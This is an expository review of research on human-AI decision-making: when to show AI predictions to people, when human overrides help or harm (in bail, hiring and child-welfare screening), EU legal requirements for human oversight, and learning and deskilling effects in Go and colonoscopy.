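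Other ways of dividing the work have given different results. In Denmark, the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI support, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and reading work fell by a third. These figures compare periods before and after the software arrived, so other changes may have contributed. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, the software replaced one of the two readers for every woman instead of sorting the cases. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement found 4% more cancers with 4% fewer recalls than two radiologists, and concludes that the benefit depends on the software and on how a programme fits it into the reading process. A hospital would have to check a cut-off that worked in Malmö on its own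 cases before using it, because the cut-off may not work with its radiologists, images and recall rate.

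## When should a person be shown the machine's prediction?

After choosing which cases people will decide, a designer must choose whether to show them the machine's prediction. The prediction gives them more information, but they may use it badly or stop checking for themselves. In the most detailed experiment on this choice, showing the prediction raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when people decided every case. When the machine decided the cases on which it was confident and people decided the rest, showing the prediction made almost no difference.

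### The design rule

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran that experiment to test a general rule. Suppose a machine gives each statement a probability, *x*, of being true, and its probabilities are well calibrated. *V*(*x*) is the chance that a person who sees *x* classifies the statement correctly. A machine working alone would answer "true" when *x* is above 50% and "false" when it is below, so its chance of being right is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. The designer compares the two:

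- If *V*(*x*) is lower than the machine's chance, the machine should decide.
- If *V*(*x*) is higher, the person should decide.

For example, if people who see "80%" are right 78% of the time, the machine should decide those cases, because it would be right 80% of the time. If people who see "50%" are right 62% of the time, people should decide, because the machine would be right only 50% of the time.

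*V*(*x*) already reflects what people know, how hard they work and how well they weigh the evidence, so the designer does not need a theory of them. The designer can estimate it from records of decisions that people made when they could see the prediction. Someone who weighed all the evidence perfectly would be at least as accurate as the machine, because they could follow its prediction whenever they had nothing to add. Under this rule, the machine therefore takes over a case only when people use its prediction poorly. If human time is expensive, the designer can subtract its cost from *V*(*x*), as in the handover rule.

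Whether to show the prediction on the remaining cases depends on the shape of *V*. *V* is convex if a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve. In that case, people who see two different probabilities do at least as well, on average, as people who see only the average of the two.

Suppose the machine gives half of a set of statements a probability of 30% and the other half 70%. The designer can show these figures, or show "50%" for every statement, which is also truthful because half of them are true. Here are two ways people might respond:

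| | Right when they see 30% or 70% | Right when they see 50% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V* is convex | 72% | 62% | Show the prediction |
| *V* is not convex | 70% | 75% | Hide it |

In the second row, people who see 30% or 70% follow the machine, while those who see 50% look the statement up. Hiding the prediction takes away useful information but makes people check, and in this case checking helps more than seeing the prediction would.

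### Simplifying the prediction

A designer can also show only whether the prediction is above or below a cut-off, rather than showing the exact figure or nothing. This can help people who react too weakly to the exact figure. Suppose a loan officer should approve anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. The officer approves applicants with an 80% chance but is too cautious to approve those with a 60% chance. If the software shows only "above 50%" for both groups, the officer may approve them all.

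Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested ways of showing an AI's score with 150 loan specialists. Those who saw only whether the score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate and decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score. They were also 6 points more accurate than those without AI. Cut-offs of 30% and 70% worked less well.

The specialists' own reading of the applications added nothing to the AI's prediction, so the AI alone would have been even more accurate. Coarsening the prediction is therefore most useful where the law or company policy requires a person to decide even though the machine predicts more accurately. It could make a specialist who has information of their own less accurate, because "above 50%" does not show how strong that information must be to justify overruling the machine.

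### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 American adults to each judge whether 30 statements were true. The statements came from a database built from Wikipedia, and about 65% were true. For each statement, participants saw an estimate of the probability that it was true from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, and could search the web before giving their own. They then learned the correct answer. Each correct classification earned them 35 cents, and accurate probabilities improved their chance of winning another $20.

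The researchers asked GPT-4o, without internet access, whether each statement was true or false and recorded how likely it was to begin its reply with each of those words. They then calibrated these probabilities by grouping statements with similar scores and replacing each score with the share of true statements in its group.

Participants were right on 73.5% of statements, and following GPT-4o every time would have scored 73.3%. But these similar averages conceal large differences between cases:

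| GPT-4o's probability that the statement is true | Person who sees it | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 65% | 67% | 65% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People were more accurate than the machine only when the probability it gave was between about 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have done better to copy it.

The estimated curve was approximately convex, and a statistical test found no evidence against convexity. The table shows what this means for disclosure when 42 statements have a probability of 24% and 58 have a probability of 81%. People who see these figures should get about 76 of the 100 right, but only about 64 if they see the average, 57%, for every statement. The best policy was therefore to show the prediction in full on every case that people decide.

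### Testing the predictions

Agarwal and colleagues used this curve to predict how accurate other policies would be. They filed an amended plan for the second stage on 30 August 2024, according to their public registration of the experiment, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*. In September, 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies.

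| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine when confident, people otherwise | The exact prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Machine when confident, people otherwise | No individual prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | The exact prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | No individual prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% |
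| Machine | – | 73.3% | Not a test condition |

The 73.5% is people's accuracy in the first stage. When people saw no individual prediction, they saw only the share of true statements among those they were judging. The three levels worked like a traffic light, but participants saw each level's average probability (24%, 57% or 81%) instead of a colour.

Dividing the cases between people and the machine helped more than showing people the prediction. The best policy scored 1.6 points higher than the machine alone and 2.6 points higher than people who saw every prediction. But on the cases left to people, showing the prediction added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The machine's confidence was low on these cases, so its predictions gave people little information.

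The prediction mattered much more when people decided every case, because those cases included the ones on which the machine was confident. The three levels worked about as well as exact figures, so a designer who wants a simpler display may lose little by using them.

Under the first two policies, people judged only the uncertain statements, and the researchers calculated the machine's accuracy on the rest. That part of the score was the same in the prediction and the result, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The policies that left everything to people were a harder test, and the method was less exact for them. It predicted that showing people the machine's prediction would add 6.2 points, but the actual gain was 3.5. It did get the order of the main policies right.

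Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether a formula could do better by combining each person's stated probability with the machine's. Their best formula was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the best policy, so collecting a human judgement on every statement and merging it with the machine's added little in this task.

### Overconfidence and reduced effort

People did worse than the machine on the cases where it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false.

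To separate this overconfidence from distrust of the machine, the researchers estimated how much weight people gave each source, using the same kind of formula as in the chest X-ray experiment. If the two sources are independent, each should get a weight of 1. Participants gave the machine's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6. Starting from even odds, someone whose own search justified 70% confidence would act as if it justified about 80%. They would treat a 70% prediction from the machine as about 66%.

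Correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting the neglect of the machine would have added only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, gave the machine's evidence far too little weight but did not overrate their own. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. Two experiments on such different tasks can't establish this, and the registered plan did not include the analysis of weights.

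A designer might try to correct people's weak response by exaggerating the machine's confidence. In a calculation based on the first stage, the best exaggeration showed 100% whenever the real figure was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. Accuracy would rise from 73.5% to 74.7% if people kept believing the figures. Once they learned what the figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, because they could no longer tell a strong prediction from a moderate one.

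Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the machine showed 100% confidence than when it showed 50%. Across all statements, showing the prediction cut the average time from 48 to 45 seconds, and participants reported using outside sources for 63% of statements, down from 69%.

This had surprisingly little effect on what people found out. The accuracy of their own information fell by an estimated 0.1 points overall, too little to distinguish from zero. The clearest loss, 2.7 points, was on statements the machine rated less than 25% likely to be true. Less effort can make *V* non-convex, as in the example where people stop looking statements up. Here, though, the loss was too small to outweigh the value of the prediction.

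### Can a less accurate machine be a better partner?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) argues that reduced effort can matter much more. In his model, a person can always find the right answer, but only with effort. Suppose the effort is worthwhile only if the machine's chance of error is above 20%. With a machine that is right 75% of the time, the person checks every case and is always right. If the machine is right 85% of the time, the person accepts its answers and so is right only 85% of the time.

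To test this, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick candidates who were good at mathematics. The candidates' scores on an international skills test determined the correct answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with an AI that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, or with no AI, and told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was. The recruiters received feedback on the first 12 applications, and only the other 32 counted.

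| | Accuracy of the recruiters | Accuracy of the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | – |
| 75% AI | About 75% | 75% |
| 85% AI | About 74% | 85% |

The weaker AI's advantage was about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The advantage was clearer, though still borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06), on a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision. Most of the advantage came from experienced recruiters.

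The evidence on effort is stronger, but it does not quite match the title. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the better AI spent about the same time, and those with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer. So the weaker AI seems to have made people work harder, but the better one did not noticeably reduce their effort.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI alone would have beaten every group that used either of the imperfect AIs. Recruiters with the 85% AI lost about 11 points by overruling it, so they would have done better if they had been less attentive. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. One AI was described as having performed "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the other as having performed "well" with "some mistakes". Either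 the wording or the figures could have changed how people behaved.

Dell'Acqua's result would imply a non-convex *V*, but it is weak evidence for one. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), by contrast, more informative predictions helped, as they should if *V* is convex. In that experiment, 110 people each took advice from one of five AIs. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Average accuracy after advice ranged from 67% to 78% across these four groups, and people did better when the separation was sharper. A designer who worries about effort can therefore try improving the machine's confidence ratings before considering a worse machine.

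### Does only the stated probability matter?

The design rule assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording of the machine's message or the cases behind the number. Under this assumption, if "70%" covers a mixture of cases at 50% and 90%, people should be right as often as when every case is at 70%.

This fails when the person and the machine share most of their information. Suppose a doctor and a machine read the same X-rays and always reach the same probability. The doctor is shown "50%" for two groups of patients. In the first group, the machine's actual estimate is 50% for everyone. In the second, it is 0% for half the patients and 100% for the other half. The doctor will be right for about half of the first group and all of the second, although the message was the same. *V*(50%) then has no single value, and a curve estimated under one policy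 can't predict the results of another.

The fact-checkers were a much easier case. They could search the web and GPT-4o could not, and the correlation between their unaided judgements and its predictions was only 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones. Still, the assumption did not hold exactly. The method predicted how accurate people would be without the machine from how well others did when they saw "65%", the average for all statements. But the machine was unsure about the statements it put at 65%, and people also found these slightly harder than average. This helps explain why people without the machine did better than predicted, and why showing its predictions improved accuracy less than predicted.

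The assumption was more accurate for individual messages. Under the three-level policy, people who saw 24% were right 73% of the time, as forecast, and people who saw 81% were right 78% of the time, against a forecast of 79%. Estimates based on their accuracy without the machine's prediction would have been 61% and 74%. Learned deferral can misjudge people's accuracy in the same way if it relies on records of people working unaided.

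People may also react to the disclosure policy itself. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it at random, so the quality of the advice was the same in both groups. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice they received when the AI sometimes withheld it, apparently because they found that AI less tiring to deal with. People who felt less knowledgeable tended to accept less. A curve based on stated probabilities would miss these effects of how often the AI gives advice.

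A clinician who sees no prediction may conclude that the machine is unsure, or that it found nothing wrong. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) shows mathematically that the best disclosure policy depends on whether people draw such conclusions, and that a policy designed for people who do may confuse those who don't. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found in a study of clinicians that withholding the AI's doubtful predictions reduced the harm from following wrong advice but caused clinicians to miss more problems (false negatives). A hospital that cares most about missed illness might reasonably prefer to show those predictions.

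If the probability alone is not enough, a designer can measure how showing the prediction affects each kind of case. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information as the expected human error without the prediction minus the expected error with it. The method shows the prediction where this value is positive and, if there is a limit on how often it can do so, chooses the cases with the highest values. Learning these values requires past cases that one person judged with the prediction and another without it.

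On benchmark datasets, this policy beat both always showing the prediction and never showing it. Two experiments with people compared it with letting participants choose when to see the prediction. The policy did better in one task and about as well in the other. Participants seemed less likely to follow a prediction the system supplied than one they had asked for, which may have reduced the benefit. The method assumes that a decision depends only on what the person sees in that case, which the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues gives reason to doubt.

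### How far the fact-checking result applies

The participants were members of the public judging politically neutral statements, and they saw the right answer after every one. Professionals may weigh evidence differently, as the radiologists did, and many never learn whether they were right. When the researchers checked 50 statements from the database, they disagreed with three of the labels and found too little evidence to judge three more, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

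The range from 33% to 69% is specific to these people and this task. A hospital or bank would have to estimate its own curve, and might find that its staff do better than the machine over a wider range or over hardly any. GPT-4o is a 2024 model. Newer models make fewer uncertain predictions, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people could add much less to a leading model of 2026.

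## Can a supervisor catch the machine's mistakes?

Supervisors catch some of a machine's mistakes, but they also overturn decisions that were right. In large studies of bail and hiring, people who overruled a machine's recommendations got worse results on average. The machine in such an arrangement may decide by default, which puts the person on the loop, or it may propose a decision that the person can reject. For an override to help, the supervisor needs:

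- to notice that a decision may be wrong;
- to know better than the machine what the right decision is;
- enough time to check before the decision takes effect;
- the authority to change it, without paying too high a price for doing so.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and 2% of them are wrong. A supervisor flags 70% of the wrong decisions, but also 5% of the right ones:

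| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Machine right | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| **Total** | **63** | **937** | **1,000** |

Only 14 of the 63 flagged decisions (22%) are wrong. The supervisor is 14 times as likely to flag a wrong decision as a right one, but there are 49 times as many right decisions. If the supervisor reverses every flagged decision, errors rise from 20 to 55, of which six are errors the supervisor missed and 49 are new.

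The same supervisor would be useful with a worse machine. If 20% of the decisions were wrong, the supervisor would catch 140 of the 200 errors and overturn 40 right decisions, leaving 100 errors in total. As the machine improves, the supervisor has to overturn a smaller share of its right decisions to avoid adding more errors than they remove. With the machine that is wrong 2% of the time, that share would have to be below about 1.4%.

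A flag is useful as a reason to investigate. If a careful second check of the 63 flagged cases reverses 90% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, the number of errors falls from 20 to about 12. The organisation carries out 63 checks to gain about eight right decisions, and nobody looks again at the six errors that the supervisor missed.

These totals count every error equally. If the machine's errors are missed cancers and a mistaken override only means an extra test, it may be reasonable to accept 49 mistaken overrides to catch 14 missed cancers.

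### Vigilance and automation bias

The example also assumes that the supervisor stays equally alert through all 1,000 decisions, which is optimistic. Baum and Laux draw on "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argues that automation often makes the remaining human work more demanding while giving people less practice at it. A person who only monitors has to follow a process they play no part in, then step in when something unusual happens.

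Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine even when available information shows it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews the research on it. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors when they act on a wrong recommendation. Pilots in highly automated cockpits are prone to omission errors because they rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. Researchers have found that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too much on a machine, and that holding people accountable can reduce automation bias.

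People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a machine after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the person. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a right answer to find, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts of what people will do, where even the best model is often wrong. Bail and hiring decisions depend on such forecasts, so too many overrides may be a greater danger there than too few.

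### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 decisions by 62 judges on whether to release defendants before trial in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored these risks from facts such as age and past arrests, and recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

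These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score, so their cases show how such defendants behave when free. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had decided.

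They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83 of 100 defendants, for example, the algorithm would release the 83 with the lowest risk scores. This kept judges from looking worse simply because they were more lenient than the algorithm.

On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

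The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey about setting money bail, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to overreact to dramatic cases, detaining more low-risk people after hearing about a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The two groups had similar experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

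The main result depends on an extrapolation, although other ways of extrapolating gave similar answers. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise for the city to identify reliably which individual judges to trust.

### Hiring managers

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found in *Discretion in Hiring* that managers who overruled a hiring test also tended to get worse results. They studied 15 companies that recruited for low-skilled service jobs. The online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they preferred. After the companies introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. This matters because the typical worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training.

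Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant from the same pool went unhired. On average, the 445 managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, their workers stayed in the job for 6% to 7% less time.

The companies did not assign discretion at random. The data also did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where better-rated applicants turned the job down. As a further check, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. These green and yellow applicants stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red ones hired before them. Greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, but that difference could be due to chance.

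Managers might have knowingly hired people who would leave sooner but work faster. Output records for about a quarter of the workers showed no sign of this. But a manager's judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs, or where the manager later works with the person hired.

### Child-welfare screeners

Overrides helped in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child-protection hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. If the score for the child's risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

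A software fault fed some wrong values into the model, often zeros, so some scores were wrong. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores staff should have seen. If staff had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated the same share of calls at each displayed score, whether or not that score was right.

Instead, they corrected many of the errors. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. Later outcomes also supported their choices. Among the calls they investigated in this range, more than half of the families with understated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

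Staff were less consistent when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all calls the tool marked as needing approval to drop, and 57% of those it marked only because of the fault. People may also be quicker to correct errors in one direction than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of mistaken sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to discount those that were too high but were more likely to accept those that were too low for violent offences.

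### Why overrides helped in one case

The hotline staff could correct for the software fault without noticing it. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct, so they could form a view of the family that differed from the score. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed, and had time to look things up. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions helped, but could not test them separately. People who have only ever worked with a score might do less well.

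This result is consistent with the findings on bail and hiring, because the researchers measured different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared how staff responded to wrong scores and to right ones. They did not test whether staff did better than a correctly working tool. Most of the bail judges did worse than such a tool, but they might well have caught a fault that deleted a defendant's criminal record.

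Whether a supervisor can catch an error depends heavily on the kind of error. If a score leaves out a family's history, anyone who reads the file can see what is missing. But a defendant with a low risk score may fail to appear in court even though nobody could have predicted it. Overruling such a forecast helps only if the supervisor has relevant information that the model lacks and weighs it correctly. Most of the judges had ample authority to override the algorithm, but their judgement was no better than its forecasts.

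The judges and hiring managers also had little chance to learn from their decisions. A judge who detains a harmless defendant never finds out that the detention was unnecessary, and the hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired.

An organisation could ask supervisors to record what they know that the machine does not before they override it. The loan officer who has read that an applicant's employer is about to close could easily do this. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting exceptions, particularly for managers who make many of them. A strict limit would also block useful overrides by the best supervisors, so it works best where an organisation has enough records to identify those supervisors.

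### The price of disagreeing

A supervisor who does know better than the machine may still hesitate to override it if that means taking the blame for what follows. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges in Kentucky who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to a judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

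Public scrutiny does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before they stood for re-election, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct barely changed, so the judges followed the algorithm more often without becoming more accurate. Accountability can reduce automation bias in an experiment, but an elected judge may find it safest to do what the algorithm recommends.

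A second layer of review can also strengthen a machine's influence. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that advised American immigration officers on whether to detain people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release, and recommendations to detain became much more common. Officers overrode these only slightly more often than before. Their supervisors then became more likely to overrule decisions to release someone, which offset some of the officers' resistance.

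### What the law requires

European law has two main provisions on human involvement in automated decisions. The one that already applies, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It allows exceptions, for example when the person has given explicit consent.

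A company might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve every decision. Wilson and colleagues point out that people can lose the regulation's protections once a human is involved, even if little is known about what that human does.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay, and banks use its scores when they decide on loans. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. The process can therefore fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a bank employee formally makes the final decision.

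The European Commission has since proposed to loosen the article. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the article would then no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft by member states dropped the proposal.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Organisations that use such systems must also have competent people oversee them, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

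Baum and Laux argue that an overseer must be prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene, to substantially reduce its risks. Someone who has to approve every decision is part of the process and may lack the distance to check it. If one person must both approve decisions and oversee the system, they recommend that someone else review the overall pattern of decisions.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The new dates depend on the type of system:

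| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

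### Does requiring oversight help?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. These rules assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green finds no good evidence that they can. An agency can then justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that a person will check it, and avoid responsibility for the resulting harm. Green writes that these policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson and colleagues).

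The bail study supports Green's doubts about human oversight, since most judges did not improve on the algorithm. But the algorithm was better than most of the judges supervising it, so the harm came from their oversight rather than from a bad algorithm that oversight had made acceptable.

De-Arteaga and colleagues are more hopeful. They want designers to help people find and correct technical faults, which are always possible, and the errors that every model makes. The Allegheny County evidence shows that people can do this under the right conditions. Green's objection applies most strongly where nobody has checked whether those conditions hold. Green would require evidence that oversight works before an agency adopts an algorithm.

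An organisation could gather such evidence by planting wrong decisions among the real ones and intercepting them before they take effect. It would need to plant a fair number to estimate the catch rate precisely. The supervisor in the earlier example caught 14 of 20 errors, which is compatible with a true catch rate of about 48% to 85%. Catching 70 of 100 planted errors would narrow the range to about 60% to 78%.

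The planted errors would have to stay rare, because people who often see mistakes will probably look harder for them. In the trial described earlier, half of the AI recommendations to one group of doctors were wrong, so the trial gives little idea of how well those doctors would catch an error that occurs once in 50 cases.

A test should also count the right decisions that supervisors overturn. A supervisor who caught all 20 errors in the example but reversed 3% of the right decisions would add 29 new errors, doing more harm than good. Even with good measurements, someone has to decide how much improvement is enough. Article 14 sets no figure, and Baum and Laux say that choosing one is difficult when there is no objective standard for "safe enough".

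## Can humans and machines learn from each other?

People and the machines they use can learn from each other, but researchers have rarely measured learning in both directions in the same system. A supervisor who reverses a machine's wrong decision corrects only one case. If the machine learns from the correction, it may get later cases right too, and the supervisor may come to understand where it fails. Each can also pick up the other's mistakes.

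### How machines learn during use

An online forum that uses a model to flag abusive messages could have its moderators help improve the model through active, interactive or sceptical learning.

In active learning, a model selects the items it classifies with the least confidence, and people label them. For example, a model that detects abusive messages scores 100,000 unlabelled messages and selects the 100 with probabilities closest to 50%. Moderators label those, the model retrains with the new labels, and the cycle repeats with the remaining messages. Labelling takes people time, and a label for a message already rated 99% likely to be abusive would do little to improve the model.

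The model is uncertain about some messages because they are ambiguous, so moderators may disagree about them too. Accuracy on hard messages is also a misleading measure of the model's overall accuracy, so the forum needs labels for a random sample as well. Punzi and colleagues class active learning as one-way, because the machine learns while the person only supplies answers. They also describe a version by Charusaie and colleagues for deferral, which asks for human answers on the cases that best reveal where the person goes wrong, so that a deferral rule needs far fewer answers.

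In interactive learning, people correct the machine's outputs or the reasons for them. For example, a model flags a message on a photography forum as abusive and highlights the words that most influenced its decision, including "shoot". A moderator marks "shoot" as irrelevant, the model adjusts, and the moderator checks how it now treats similar messages. Correcting the reasons also helps when the output is right. If an abusive message happens to contain "shoot", confirming only the verdict could strengthen the model's mistaken association between the word and abuse.

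Some systems must retrain to learn from a person's correction, and the person cannot see exactly how they use it. Others store the correction as a separate rule that takes effect immediately and can be inspected, but Punzi and colleagues note that these systems are typically more complex. Kulesza and colleagues, whose principles Wiethof adopts, recommend that a system act on every correction, let users reverse it and change its reasoning only gradually.

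In sceptical learning, the machine questions a human label that it doubts. The moderator and the model label each message separately. If they disagree, the model calculates its doubt, as Mazzoni and colleagues explain:

doubt = (model's probability for its own label × model's record) − (model's probability for the person's label × person's record)

A "record" is how often the final decision has matched that member's past uses of the label. Suppose the moderator labels a message "harmless", with a record of 95% for that label, and the model labels it "abusive":

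| Model | Calculation | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, good record | 0.80 × 0.90 − 0.20 × 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Confident, poor record | 0.80 × 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Unsure, good record | 0.55 × 0.90 − 0.45 × 0.95 | 0.07 |

With a threshold of 0.3, only the first model prompts the moderator to reconsider. The moderator then keeps or changes the label, and the model is retrained on the final label. Because of the threshold, a new model rarely prompts the moderator to reconsider until it has built up a good record.

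Like BRIDGET, sceptical learning treats the person's final label as correct, so if the moderator accepts a mistaken objection, the model learns the mistake. The model's track record also improves and the moderator's gets worse, so the model will object more readily next time.

### Go players after superhuman programs

People can become better at using a machine without becoming better at the task. In three of the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-examined, participants learned to follow a machine that outperformed them, but that does not show they could do better alone. Professional Go players provide a better test of whether people learn the task itself, because they study with programs but compete without them.

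In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to judge the quality of the moves and generated 58 billion alternative game patterns for comparison. They focused on what changed after programs such as AlphaGo appeared.

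Shin and colleagues conclude that superhuman AI "may have improved" human decisions. The improvement coincided with an increase in moves that no one had played before in the recorded games. This suggests that the programs led players to explore options that human players had traditionally neglected.

The caution is reasonable, because strong programs reached the whole profession at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. A program also scored the moves, so players who memorised the openings it rated highly would score higher even if they understood the game no better. Still, players did make better moves without help. They also had unusually good conditions for learning. Unlike most doctors or loan officers, they could replay each decision with a program, see which moves it recommended and try the idea in their next match.

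### Doctors without their usual help

A person who relies on a machine may also lose skill through lack of practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

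| Period and method | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. In the later period, the software appeared to augment doctors, who did better with it than without it, but they did no better with it than they had alone before it arrived. If using AI lowers people's unaided performance, trials that compare the same doctors with and without it will exaggerate the benefit. Budzyń and colleagues think this may have happened in earlier colonoscopy trials.

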